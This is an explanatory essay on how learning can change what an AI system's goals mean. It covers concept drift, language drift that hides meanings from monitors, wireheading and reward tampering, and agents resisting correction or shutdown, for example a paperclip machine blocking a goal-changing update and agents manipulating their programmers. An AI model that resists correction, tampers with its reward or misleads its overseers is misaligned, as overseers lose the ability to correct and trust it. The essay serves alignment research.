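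De Blanc called his method ad hoc and listed other limitations. It applies only to models with a finite number of states, requires the agent to keep the same sensors and movements, and would take too much computation for large models. Different runs of the search also produced different maps, which could imply different values.

Defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensory input avoids translation, because the set of possible inputs does not change when the theory does. De Blanc rejected this because people want changes in the world, and an agent with such a goal might manipulate its input instead.

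#### Easier and harder replacements

How hard it is to carry a goal from an old theory to a new one depends on how the two theories are related. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argued that researchers had treated several problems as one. In the easiest cases, a law connects each old concept to a new one, as when physicists explained heat by the motion of molecules. An agent that wanted to keep a room warm could then keep the molecules moving at a certain average speed.

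Pain is harder, because different patterns of brain activity can produce it in different people, and in chimpanzees. An agent that had identified pain with one pattern would miss pain produced by the others. Concepts are harder still when the same word means different things in different theories. Newton and Einstein both used "mass", but Pärnpuu follows the philosopher Paul Feyerabend in denying that any logical rule turns one concept into the other. An agent would have to understand both theories to judge what a goal about mass should now mean.

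A goal can become ambiguous even when only the agent's surroundings change. Pärnpuu adapts de Blanc's corridor by putting the agent in the second row of a square grid. The agent can move only left and right, and it still has to reach the right-hand end. If the top row turns out to have an extra square, the furthest point on the right is in a row that the agent cannot enter. "The right end" could mean the end of the agent's own row, where it can stop, or that furthest point, in which case it would regard its goal as impossible.

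### Correcting a concept or corrupting it

Learning more about something doesn't necessarily change a goal that refers to it. The philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that a word such as "gold" or "water" refers to whatever has the same underlying nature as the samples people use it for. On this view, "diamond" referred to a form of carbon long before anyone had heard of carbon. A diamond collector who learns to test crystal structure and stops buying glass imitations still has the same goal, but makes fewer mistakes in pursuing it.

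This defence works only if the collector's goal depends on what the stones are made of. If she wanted clear, hard, sparkling stones of any material, good enough glass would satisfy her, and switching to buying only carbon would be a real change in her goal. A neural network trained only on genuine diamonds could have learned either goal, just as the agent in the mazes learned to seek green doors instead of exits.

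Samples also leave some cases undecided. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but is heavier because it has two extra neutrons. A diamond maximiser that learns about neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. Its old carbon samples shared both their chemistry and their typical weight, so it cannot determine from them which property matters.

Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person in the moral sense. Everyone might agree on facts such as that chimpanzees can plan and feel empathy but have a smaller frontal cortex than humans and no language like ours, and still have to decide how much those facts matter. An agent that redefined "person" in terms of brain parts would make that moral decision as a side effect of updating its scientific beliefs.

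Keeping a concept's old boundary can also be unsafe. Pärnpuu points out that a few centuries ago, many societies did not count enslaved people as persons. A machine that adopted that usage and never changed it would have preserved a terrible mistake. A concept can also become outdated because the world changes. Pärnpuu imagines a medical system that recognises humans by biological features, such as body parts and temperature ranges. Such a system could harm a patient with artificial limbs and a computer chip in the brain, even though its definition of a human had never drifted.

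The reason for a change is a better guide to whether it corrects or corrupts a concept than the change's size or direction. Suppose the robot starts counting cows as pets because it learns that they form attachments to people. If the owner wanted pets protected because of such attachments, the robot has corrected its concept. Suppose instead that the robot's score depends on the proportion of pets that are well fed, and it counts cows as pets because they are easy to feed, which has nothing to do with why the owner cares about pets. If the robot adds the cows in order to raise its score, this is representation hacking. If training moved the boundary because doing so raised the score, without the robot planning it, the change is drift, but it still corrupts the concept.

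A useful check is to ask whether the robot would have made the same change if cows had been hard to feed. The check can still give the wrong answer, since people sometimes find good reasons for conclusions that happen to suit them. It also requires knowing the owner's purpose. An owner who keeps pets for indoor company may consider a cow's affection irrelevant, and would regard the first robot's change as an error too.

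Some apparent drift is a fault the concept had from the start. Herd and colleagues describe an agent that begins by making people happy in ordinary ways and later decides it could do better by forcibly giving them heroin. Its concept of happiness may have grown to include a drugged stupor, or it may always have included one and the agent only later discovered how to cause it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the second case "perverse instantiation". If an early checkpoint already counted a drugged person as happy, the concept probably did not drift.

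In other cases, the right response is to abandon the concept. Pärnpuu imagines a medieval inventor who thinks that witches cause disease and builds a machine to reduce disease by killing them. If the machine measures its success by the amount of disease, it can learn that killing them does not help and look for another cause. If its final goal is to eliminate witches, it gets no such feedback. A translation method that searched for the nearest equivalent in the new theory might even lead it to keep killing the people who fitted the old description.

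### Why "ask me first" has the same weakness

Telling the agent to ask its programmers whenever it is unsure how to apply a goal can have the same problem, because that instruction also relies on concepts. In Arbital's example, an agent believes programmers consist of carbon atoms, then discovers that there are only quantum fields and no longer knows whom to ask.

Even an ordinary instruction like "check with me before you do anything I might not like" could come to cover different things. An agent that learns to predict its owner's answers with 99% accuracy might come to count a prediction as checking. If the owner dies or sells the company, "me" could mean the original person, the new manager or whoever has the password. "Anything I might not like" requires the agent to judge the owner's preferences, which it was supposed to ask about.

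"Do what I mean" leaves even more to interpretation. Herd and colleagues think it is not much easier to define than a goal such as satisfying human preferences. They see some promise in having an agent follow directions from a carefully defined person or group. The agent might misread whom it should obey if that definition is too loose, but a rigid definition would invite outsiders to exploit it and take control.

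These instructions have an advantage over a goal such as "make people happy". As long as the agent's concept of asking remains sound, its questions can bring other mistakes to someone's attention. If it asks whether cows are pets, the owner can say no. Herd gave this advantage more weight in a 2024 addition to *The alignment stability problem*, where he argued that people could monitor and correct changes in an agent that follows instructions. The concept of asking needs more protection than the agent's other concepts, because if it drifts, the owner may never hear about the error.

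### How reward can change what words mean

In experiments on language drift, words change their meaning during training. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019), Lee, Cho and Kiela trained one small model to translate French into English and another to translate English into German. They then connected the two, so that the first translated French picture captions into English and the second translated that English into German. From then on, training depended only on the quality of the German.

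The researchers measured translation quality with BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how closely a translation's wording matches a reference translation. The German score rose from 16.30 to 24.51, while the English score fell from 27.18 to 12.38. The English became repetitive and lost much of its grammar, but the second model could often still use it.

Some words acquired new meanings. One version of the first model wrote "punk" instead of "child" in 15 of the 35 captions whose reference translation contained "child". No training text had linked the two words. In one example, the first model described a punk sitting on something broken, and the second model correctly produced the German for a child sitting on a rock.

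Whether the code or the meaning changed depends on the reader. The two models were using "punk" as a new code for the same thing, since a child in the French was still a child in the German, but for an English speaker the word had come to cover toddlers. A person monitoring the messages would be misled for the same reason a fixed readout fails when neurons drift. If someone had given the first model an English goal about punks, the goal might have applied to children, although Lee and colleagues did not test this.

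The experiments tested ways to keep the English intact. One version added a reward for sentences to which a separate language model, trained on Wikipedia text, assigned high probability. Another kept that reward and added one for messages that helped an image-search model find the picture the caption described.

| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
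| Only the second model learns | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both learn, reward for German only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| With a reward for likely English | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| With rewards for likely English and matching pictures | 23.65 | 27.87 |

A reward for likely English preserves grammar better than meaning. As Lee and colleagues point out, "democracy is a political system" is good English but a poor description of two elephants and a lion. They saw no substitutions like "punk" in the version that also used pictures, which tied the words to something the two models could not change.

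Lu, Singhal and colleagues found a similar loss in the same translation game in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020). The German score rose by 11.32 points while the English score fell by 10.2. To counter this, they briefly trained a copy of the first model on the task, then had the original imitate the copy's messages for a limited number of steps. Repeating this raised the German score by 12.6 points without reducing the English score. When they switched back to ordinary training partway through, the English deteriorated quickly. This suggests that the pressure towards drift persisted throughout training and did not come from an unlucky start.

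Only some kinds of language drift change what words mean. Lu and colleagues distinguish changes in word meaning from the loss of grammar, as when "is it a cat?" becomes "is cat?", and from messages that no longer match the sender's actions, as when the sender agrees to one trade and makes another. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023), a review of the field, describes "pragmatic drift", in which a speaker and a listener adapt to each other until the speaker assumes an interpretation that a human would not share. Pragmatic drift could be hard to notice in a fluent message.

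#### Reasoning text in newer models

The same concern now applies to the reasoning that language models write out before they answer. Developers train many of these models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards a correct final answer but often not readable steps. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) applies the older term "language drift" to this setting.

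DeepSeek saw an early case in 2025, when a model it had trained this way mixed languages in its reasoning. The company added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the text easier to read but slightly reduced performance. Readers can see mixed languages at once, but a familiar English word with a private meaning would be harder to notice because the reasoning would still look readable. Researchers could test for this by replacing the word with a supposed synonym and checking whether the model's answer changed.

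### Whether capable systems settle on the same concepts

The translation models could redefine "punk" because nothing outside their conversation penalised the change. A system that has to predict and act in the real world has less freedom to redefine its concepts. If many capable systems end up with similar concepts, a goal stated in those concepts might keep its meaning through a good deal of learning.

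The AI researcher John Wentworth has developed this idea as the natural abstraction hypothesis. It predicts that many kinds of learner will settle on roughly the concepts that people use, because those concepts summarise whatever information about a thing is relevant elsewhere. A learner can predict how a ball will roll from its position and speed, without tracking its individual molecules. Arbital describes a similar hope for the diamond maximiser. The simplest good explanation of the world might already contain diamond as a category, and the programmers would then only have to find that category.

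In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues offered evidence that different models come to represent things in similar ways. They compared vision models with language models by giving one the pictures and the other the captions. For each picture, they found the others that the vision model placed closest to it, then checked whether the language model placed the matching captions close together. More capable language models generally agreed better with the vision models. Huh and colleagues suggested that models converge because they learn about the same reality, and because fewer representations work well when a model has to handle more tasks.

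The highest agreement they measured was only about 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they left open how much of the gap was noise and how much was real difference. Pictures and captions also carry different information, so a model trained only on pictures might never fully converge with one trained only on captions.

Two systems could agree perfectly in this way and still draw a concept's boundary in different places. Suppose two robots place animals on the same scale from typical pet to typical livestock, with dogs at 0, rabbits at 0.3, goats at 0.6 and cows at 0.8, so they agree on which animals are most alike. If one counts everything below 0.5 as a pet and the other everything below 0.9, they still disagree about goats and cows. Similarly, after fine-tuning, Tsatsos's probes still ranked requests well but needed a new threshold.

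Convergence is most plausible for physical concepts because observations expose mistakes about them. A chemist who confuses carbon with silicon will make predictions that fail. But two agents who agree on everything a chimpanzee can do and feel can still disagree about whether it is a person in the moral sense, without ever encountering an experiment that proves one of them wrong.

There is a better case for expecting agents to converge on what people mean by evaluative words. An agent that deals with people has to predict what will offend them, what they will pay for and what they will call cruel. Pärnpuu notes that speech and behaviour provide evidence about social concepts, so an agent could learn even complicated ones by observing people. But an agent can understand a concept without adopting it as a goal, just as a fraudster may know exactly what people mean by honesty without trying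 to be honest.

Learning how people use a concept now also doesn't settle how to extend it to cases they have never considered or still dispute. Researchers could examine this by giving increasingly capable models two sets of borderline cases, one physical and one moral. The physical cases might include whether carbon-14 behaves like ordinary carbon in various reactions, and the moral cases whether chimpanzees or people with largely artificial bodies deserve particular protections. If agreement among the models rose with capability only on the physical cases, convergence would do little to protect goals such as "do not harm persons" from drift. If it rose on both, the researchers would still have to rule out that the models were repeating the same opinions from similar training data.

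## Why fixing the goals and letting them grow each carry a risk

To keep an AI system's motives from drifting, designers could write its goals into the program so that learning can't change them. Herd and colleagues describe this as the most common proposal in the literature on safe general AI. They object that the concepts those goals rely on would still change as the system learns. They also consider letting an agent acquire goals by association, as people do. This could protect its values when a single concept shifts, but its motives would drift, and it might find ways to make its goals easier to satisfy.

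### The argument step by step

The argument begins with the empirical claim that a learning agent changes its representations. Experiments on brains and artificial networks support this claim for changes in how concepts are encoded. The dilemma depends on changes in what concepts mean, for which there is less evidence. The translation models that came to write "punk" for "child" show that reward can change what a word refers to, but those models were small and little else constrained their vocabulary.

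The argument also assumes that a hard-wired goal depends on representations. This is almost true by definition, because a goal about happy people has no effect until some part of the agent can recognise them. Designers could freeze the part of the network that does this, but it would keep its early mistakes and might misinterpret signals from the rest of the network as the representations there changed.

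Together, these claims imply that learning can change what a fixed goal requires. How often this would happen and how much harm it would do are empirical questions. Herd and colleagues think that preventing both kinds of drift would require specifying the goal completely by hand, without using the machine's intelligence to interpret it. They consider this impossible or impractically slow for a goal such as human happiness.

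The other half of the argument is that value spreads. Through secondary reinforcement, concepts that predict success become goals themselves, so the agent comes to value many things directly. Its values could then survive even if it lost the belief that first justified them, as when a former believer still helps the poor. Herd and colleagues offer this protective effect as a hypothesis, and it has the least evidence of all their empirical premises.

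This spread is motivational drift almost by definition, because nobody chooses in advance which concepts will gain value. The process that preserves one person's charity can also produce less admirable goals. Herd and colleagues point out that people pursue wealth, redecorating and stamp collecting while their neighbours go hungry. Whether the protection is worth the drift is another empirical question, and the chapter has no measurements of either. It also leaves open whether a mixed design could reduce both risks.

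### Many weak constraints

The protective mechanism resembles one that the AI researcher Richard Loosemore had proposed in 2007. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) takes its title from a thought experiment in which a machine programmed to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a chemical involved in reward. Loosemore found it incoherent that a machine could be too intelligent for anyone to stop and still believe that benevolence might mean forcing this on people.

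He thought the scenario assumed a design he called canonical logical AI. In such a system, each symbol stands for a definite thing, a few statements define the system's goals, and a formula scores every possible state of the world. A mistake in one goal statement can then misdirect everything the system does.

Loosemore's alternative, "swarm relaxation", is a system of many simple elements, most of which have no clear meaning on their own. Each element keeps adjusting its state to fit many weak constraints that link it to others, until the network settles into a state that satisfies most of them. Motivation works the same way, so it takes a lot of context into account and has no single point of failure.

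Judging plans by many concepts could help an agent reject a plan that does well on only a few of them. Suppose an agent judges the dopamine plan by adding up its scores on 100 concepts, each with a weight of 0.01. The plan scores +1 on 20 of them, such as pleasure and freedom from pain, and −1 on the other 80, such as consent, friendship and privacy. The total is 0.20 − 0.80 = −0.60, so the agent rejects the plan, whereas an agent that cared only about pleasure would give it the top score.

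Suppose learning distorts the concept of consent so that it favours the plan. The total rises only to −0.58. It would take 31 such reversals to make the total positive. If each of the 80 opposing concepts has a 10% chance of reversing, independently of the others, the chance that at least 31 reverse is about one in 100 billion.

The result depends on the errors being independent. If the 80 concepts share a weakness that has a 10% chance of reversing them all at once, each is as reliable as before, but the agent now has a 10% chance of approving the plan.

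A reader objected to Loosemore that errors in the constraints might be correlated. Loosemore answered that the constraints in such a system are small and extremely independent, so a wildly inconsistent belief would have trouble surviving. He compared them to the molecules of a gas, where a small group has almost no effect on the whole. He accepted that nobody could give a mathematical guarantee for such a system, and proposed that developers raise it from infancy while watching for deviations.

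The comparison with a gas works for random motion, but a wind moves all the molecules in the same direction. The assumption that the elements vary independently also fits poorly with the rest of the design, because the constraints exist to bring them into agreement. This should help the network correct an isolated error, but if many elements are wrong in the same way, it could make the others wrong too.

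Large neural networks are the closest existing systems to what Loosemore described, and some of them show a common shift. Emergent misalignment is one example, and in one model Nadaf prevented it by removing activity along a small set of directions. These results show that a few shared factors can influence much of the behaviour of a system with billions of weights. They do not refute Loosemore's design, because he did not propose to build an AI by training a language model.

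Loosemore also argued that humans are about seven billion working swarm relaxation systems, while there are no general AIs of the logical kind. The comparison is weaker than it looks because nobody had built a swarm relaxation AI with general abilities either, as he concedes in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of the paper. Humans also have inherited drives, bodies and societies, any of which might explain some of their stability.

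#### Why learned values might still shift together

*Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* (2015), a blog post in reply to Loosemore, accepts his point about context. A machine that could misread "make people happy" as badly as the Nanny does would already have failed much simpler tests, such as a request to put a red block on a green one. The post then raises the possibility that values an AI learned correctly in tests might extend to new situations in ways people would reject, once the AI became far more capable.

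One of its examples starts from a commenter's suggestion, on a related post, that concern for animals grows slowly among people partly because they eat meat. An AI that started with human views on animals but never needed food would lack this restraint, and might come to value a cow's life as much as a person's. The bias could run the other way on energy use, because an AI needs electricity as people need food. A difference in needs would affect many concepts together, such as harm, murder, farming and food, so many weak constraints would not average out the bias.

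Watching an AI grow up might not expose such a difference. The post describes a person with very little emotional empathy who was socially successful, even charismatic, but believed until a rather late age that crying was a tactic for winning sympathy. This single anecdote shows how someone can behave appropriately in many situations while misunderstanding what other people feel.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel was more optimistic. He conjectured that an AI would very likely come to act on human values if people taught it those values consistently, in real interactions, while it grew from below human intelligence to human level. His conjecture assumes that the AI has little computing power to spare. It covers growth only up to human level, so it doesn't address the main concern in the post, which is what happens beyond that level.

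### Why an agent might rewrite its own goals

Agents that can edit themselves face a further part of the dilemma. Herd and colleagues illustrate it with an implant that produces constant ecstasy. In their version, it switches off long enough each day for its owner to meet physical needs, and it has none of the usual drawbacks of drugs. Someone who judged the offer by their present goals would refuse it, because they would stop caring about those goals and nobody would pursue them, but someone who wanted the most total future pleasure would accept.

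In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) proved a set of results about this difference. In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards between 0 and 1. Its utility function, the rule it uses to score outcomes, returns the latest reward. A bug in the interface lets the agent submit a command that replaces this function with one that always returns 1.

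What the agent does depends on how it evaluates the future:

- A "hedonistic" agent scores each future moment with whatever utility function it will have by then.
- An "ignorant" agent uses its present utility function but assumes that it will go on choosing moves as it does now.
- A "realistic" agent also uses its present utility function, and correctly predicts how the change would affect its later moves.

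Suppose the agent averages 0.5 reward per move when it plays properly and would average 0.1 if it became indifferent to how it played. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a steady reward of r per move is worth r/(1 − γ), or 10r.

| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of replacing it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Replaces the goal |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Has no preference, so may replace it by accident |
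| Realistic | 5 | 1 | Keeps the goal |

In the general proofs, a hedonistic agent can get a value of at most 1/(1 − γ) from any plan, and it reaches that maximum by permanently setting its utility to 1. A realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will make only changes that keep its later actions optimal by its original goal. It can still make changes such as speeding up its code, and its designers don't have to penalise self-modification.

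This result also counts against Loosemore's prediction that a logical AI would notice that its own reasoning was fallible and become safe by turning itself into a swarm relaxation system. A realistic agent would make that change only if it expected the new design to serve its present goal at least as well. If that goal were bad, understanding context better would not by itself make the agent want to abandon it.

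#### What the proof leaves out

The proof for realistic agents covers deliberate rewriting, so it doesn't show that an agent is safe from drift. Everitt and colleagues do not count ordinary learning as self-modification, even when it changes how the agent responds to a situation. Their utility functions score sequences of actions and sensory inputs, so the terms of the goal never change meaning. The proof therefore doesn't address such changes in meaning, which make a fixed goal risky in the first half of the dilemma.

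It also requires the agent to know how each change would affect it, an assumption Everitt and colleagues hoped later work would relax. A realistic agent also protects bad goals as well as good ones. If the designers misspecified the original utility function, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they intended the agent to keep learning what people value, it may modify itself so that it stops learning.

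The protection weakens further in an agent whose values have spread by association. Herd and colleagues suggest that people have learned to value the idea of new pleasures in general, because new pleasures have been rewarding before. Someone could then accurately imagine life with the implant, judge it by their present values and still want it. An artificial agent might accept a similar change to its motivations for the same reason, so letting goals grow could lead to motivation hacking.

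Predictions about what such an agent would do next vary. Herd and colleagues expect it to protect its own existence, and they warn that it might try to eliminate humans as the only certain way to prevent interference. Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that cares only about surviving to enjoy its false rewards, but they allow for a milder outcome in which it doesn't care whether anyone shuts it down. They did not work out which conditions would lead to each outcome.

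### Why simulated success is harder to prevent

The realistic chess agent could also cheat by leaving its utility function alone and altering the chess program to report a high reward after every move. Everitt and colleagues state that their proof does not exclude this. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes software for demonstrating general reinforcement learning, includes a demonstration designed to illustrate this kind of cheating. The paper describes taking over the reward signal as, almost by definition, the most rational course for an agent that wants to maximise reward.

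That conclusion applies to agents that choose actions by predicting future reward. Training with reward does not necessarily produce such an agent. In Alex Turner's account of value drift, the agent need not think about reward at all.

An agent that judges everything by its present goals can still find representation hacking attractive. Those goals give it a reason to reject a plan that would make it stop caring about rabbits, but maybe not a convincing simulation of rabbits that has most of the features it values.

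Suppose looking after a real rabbit takes 5 units of effort and running a simulated one takes 1. An agent with 100 units can look after 20 real rabbits or run 100 simulated ones. If the simulated rabbits share nine-tenths of the features that have gained value by association, and so count for 0.9 each, the agent scores 90 for the simulation and 20 for the real animals. Herd and colleagues think any associative spread of value would make simulations attractive in this way, since designers can make them resemble the real thing in almost every respect. They offer the popularity of video games as weak evidence that people are similarly attracted to simulations.

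One proposal is to define the agent's goals so carefully that simulations cannot satisfy them. Its proponents think defining worthwhile goals is already so hard that this may add relatively little difficulty. But the definition would need a concept of what is real, and further learning could change that concept too.

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) propose an agent that treats reward as evidence about what is valuable, rather than as the goal. A constraint based on the agent's beliefs removes its incentive to tamper with the reward, so designers do not have to list every form of tampering. Herd and colleagues probably refer to this proposal when they describe a rule against actions that the agent expects to change its model of the world.

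If the rule covered every belief, it would forbid feeding a hungry rabbit, because the agent expects that to change the world for the better. The rule makes more sense if it covers only the agent's beliefs about what is valuable. Suppose an agent is 60% sure that its owner wants real rabbits. If it asks, it expects a yes with 60% probability and a no with 40%, so its average confidence after the answer will be 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, the same as before. If it rigs the reward signal to favour simulations, it knows in advance which way its confidence will shift, so the rule would forbid this. Herd and colleagues thought the idea might work but was complicated enough to introduce risks of its own.

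An agent could also manipulate the people who judge it. Yudkowsky argued that an AI with the goal of maximising its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore replied that an AI required to check with its programmers before acting would have to ask before rewiring them. Both can be right because they were discussing different rules. Rewiring could raise the programmers' satisfaction, but a requirement to ask first rules it out as long as the agent's concept of asking stays sound.

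### Cheap choice of thoughts, careful choice of actions

Judging every option by a full prediction of its results would help prevent motivation hacking, but it would be slow. Herd and colleagues expect that an agent that predicted a whole future for every possible line of thought would fall far behind one that used stored values at least to choose its thoughts. They suggest a hybrid that selects thoughts by stored value and evaluates actions with a model of the world.

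Suppose a decision involves 1,000 possible lines of thought and ten possible actions. A full prediction takes 100 units of computation, and looking up a stored value takes 1. Predicting the results of every thought and action would take 101,000 units. The hybrid would look up values for the thoughts and make full predictions only for the actions, using 1,000 units on each, or about a fiftieth as much computation in total. If the agent considered editing its own motivations, it would have to predict the consequences and judge them by its present goals before acting.

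The saving brings back some of the risk, because stored values can drift and would control which plans and objections reach the final check. The check could reject a harmful plan but could not choose a better one that the agent never considered. If thinking about some side effect had never been useful, the agent might also stop looking for it when making predictions.

Thinking can also change the agent directly. Herd and colleagues warn that an agent might alter its representations by directing its own learning and attention. In the hybrid, stored values would guide attention, so the agent could gradually adopt a more convenient picture of the world without taking any action that triggered the full evaluation. When that evaluation did run, it would apply the original goal to a distorted picture.

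### Where language models fit

Current language models do not fit neatly on either side of the dilemma. Developers choose the training data and rewards and often write instructions in ordinary language, but they do not write a goal into the model's code. The models also do not acquire goals quite as people do, because they learn from text and from outside judgements of their answers, whereas a person's values grow out of needs such as food and company.

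Herd and colleagues argued that an AI could be very intelligent and still badly misunderstand happiness, because it could not fully apply its intelligence to a goal that people had coded by hand. Written instructions solve part of this problem. A language model can use everything it has learned about language and people to interpret "make this customer happy", so it is much less likely to take the instruction absurdly literally. But its interpretation depends on the concepts it has learned, so further training can change how it responds to the same words.

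The dilemma matters little while a released model's weights stay fixed, but it returns whenever developers fine-tune the model.

The proofs about self-modification are harder to apply to language models. A language model produces text according to tendencies that training has strengthened, without needing a separate component to calculate future reward. This is closer to choosing thoughts by stored value. When the model reasons at length, it may also predict an action's result and compare it with its instructions, as in the hybrid. However, the same weights produce the prediction and the comparison, so the standard is not fixed in the way Herd and colleagues had in mind.

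How much this matters depends on what people want the system to do. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that developers need an AI that follows instructions in safe ways, not one with long-term goals that would remain safe however hard it pursued them. This should leave more room for error in the AI's motivations. The argument is plausible for limited tasks under supervision, where a slightly wrong motive may never affect the result. It is less reassuring if drift affects how the system understands instructions or safety.

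### How Herd's position changed

In 2018, leaving aside the danger of hacking, Herd and his co-authors leaned towards copying the human motivation system. They expected an AI with such a system to be easier to build than one with hard-wired goals. They also thought most people were arguably benevolent enough that, with nearly unlimited power, they would dramatically improve other people's material lives.

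By 2023, Herd was less sure that human stability would carry over to AI. In *The alignment stability problem*, he still thought that most people keep their important values through large changes in belief, but he noted that they do so only over a fairly short life. They may also need continuing rewards to do so, such as the pleasure of making someone else happy. Building that reward into a powerful AI to keep its values steady could have bad side effects, such as a universe full of imitations of happy humans. This would be a form of representation hacking.

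Herd also raised the possibility that an AI with many values might end up with only one of them after reflecting on its goals and modifying itself. It might then lose the variety that protects against a change in any single concept. Herd had no experiment to test this.

In his note of September 2024, he favoured AI that follows instructions and that people can correct. He expected developers to build such systems first because they would be easier to make. He did not expect anyone to solve the stability problem for systems with many values until superintelligent AI could help. This approach accepts that an AI may drift and relies on people to repair the damage.

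Relying on human correction brings a different danger, which Herd called severe. Competing people would each control an AI capable of improving itself, and the outcome would depend on what those people wanted. Correction also requires an agent that, unlike the realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues, does not resist changes to its goals. Designers would have to make accepting correction part of what the agent wants. Herd had pointed out in the 2023 essay that this adds one more goal for the agent to balance against the others.

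Some researchers are still working on the human-like approach. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* discusses how to build human social drives into an AI's source code and how values develop. A child might take pride in knowing everything about Disney princesses because older children they admire do, or because their love of the films has gradually become part of their self-image. The essay suggests that the second process helps explain why some people are motivated to find and share the truth, a trait developers may want in an AI.

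Herd later wrote that he no longer thought the human-like framing was adequate, even for an AI fairly similar to a person. He thought such an AI would probably lack human social instincts, because researchers would find them hard to reverse-engineer. Even with those instincts, people often behave badly outside the society that keeps them in check, and an AI would not live under the same conditions. He added that ordinary people have gone along with atrocities, sometimes because they feared for their families.

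## Whether greater capability makes goals more stable

Herd came to think that people's good behaviour depends partly on society restraining them. A capable AI might keep its goals without such restraint. If it understood that new goals would make it act against its present ones, it would have a reason to prevent the change. On this view, motivational drift should become rarer as AI systems become more capable. The argument is stronger for some kinds of goals than for others, and greater capability could also give a system new reasons to change.

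### The argument for stability

In 2008, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that efficient goal-directed systems would develop the same few subgoals without being programmed to, whatever their main goal was. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) lists four of them: becoming more efficient, protecting the main goal from change, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. Nick Bostrom developed the idea in 2012 and 2014. He used the term "goal-content integrity" for the protection of final goals, which are the goals an agent pursues for their own sake.

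The argument for it has five steps:

1. An agent has goals about the future, and it judges its options by the goals it has now.
2. Its later actions will depend on the goals it has later.
3. If its goals change, its later actions will usually serve its present goals less well.
4. The agent can foresee this and can prevent the change at an acceptable cost.
5. It therefore prevents the change.

*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) applies this reasoning to a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which is considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead. Its goal is still paperclips while it deliberates, so it compares the two options by how many paperclips each would produce. Keeping the goal would produce far more.

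Greater capability matters most in helping a machine foresee and prevent changes to its goal. Suppose the machine expects to make 100 paperclips a day for 1,000 days, and it learns that the next software update has a 20% chance of replacing its goal. The expected loss is 20,000 paperclips, so it would give up as many as 200 days of production to remove the risk. If removing the risk meant losing 300 days, it would accept the update. A less capable machine might never realise that the update threatened its goal.

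Something can be useful without being worth pursuing. Gallow writes in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but that he is not at all likely to try to become one, given the time it would take and the chance of failure. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nate Sharadin adds that anyone making arguments of this kind has to explain what it means to "promote" a goal. If it means making success more likely, they also have to say more likely than what.

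Gallow tested the claim with decision theory. He imagined a perfectly rational agent with randomly chosen desires and asked whether it would be more likely to choose some kinds of action than chance would predict. He found no such bias towards survival, acquiring resources or improving its own intelligence, which make up most of Bostrom's list. He did find a bias towards preserving its desires, which Bostrom calls goal-content integrity. The result is weak, however, because a bias in Gallow's sense could be as small as choosing one of two options 51% of the time.

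There are also exceptions, such as Gallow's example of an agent that wants to push the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pushing the left button would make it want only to push the right one, and pushing the right button would make it want only to push the left one. Preserving its goal has no value here, because changing goals is the best way to achieve its current goal.

More realistic exceptions involve other agents. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) suggests that an agent might change its goals so that it always honours contracts, because others would then be more willing to deal with it. The paperclip machine might also comply if a more powerful AI ordered it to care about ecosystems. In both cases the agent changes its goals because doing so serves its present goals. Such cases could become common if many capable AI systems had to bargain with one another and could inspect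 each other's goals.

### Whether abandoning a goal is irrational

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, choosing suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing ends for good reasons. The argument for goal stability relies only on means-rationality, because it is supposed to apply to any capable agent, whatever its ends. In their view, an agent that drops a goal does not violate means-rationality.

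A critic of the paper simplified one of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a certain button on the first day. She paints all day but never presses it, and on the second day she stops painting. Means-rationality does not require her to continue, because she no longer has the goal. She therefore seems never to have failed to pursue the goal while she had it.

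The critic replies that Marian went wrong when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted a blue wall then and keeping that goal was necessary for getting one. Southan and colleagues considered this objection. They agree that Marian would normally be irrational if she made sure she would lack some other means, such as paint. But they treat the goal itself as an exception, because any failure that results from abandoning a goal comes after the agent has stopped having it.

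The two sides disagree about what Marian cares about on the first day. If she cares about the colour of the wall, she succeeds if she presses the button and fails if she doesn't, whatever she wants later. If she cares only about not failing at the goals she has at the time, she won't fail either way, so she has no reason to press the button and the slightest inconvenience would deter her.

Herd objected that a goal of the second kind is hardly a goal. Someone who tells their boss that finishing a report is a goal, but doesn't want it finished, is more or less lying. This seems right for goals about the state of the world. A person who wants the wall to be blue tomorrow has a reason today to prevent anything that would stop that, including a change in what they want.

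Other goals do seem to fit what Southan and colleagues describe. Thirsty people want water, but they have no reason to stay thirsty. An AI assistant might similarly want to answer the current request and have no preference about what it will want next week. Such an assistant would not protect its goal, even if extremely capable. How far capability stabilises goals therefore depends on what kind of goals training produces, which cannot be predicted from the argument.

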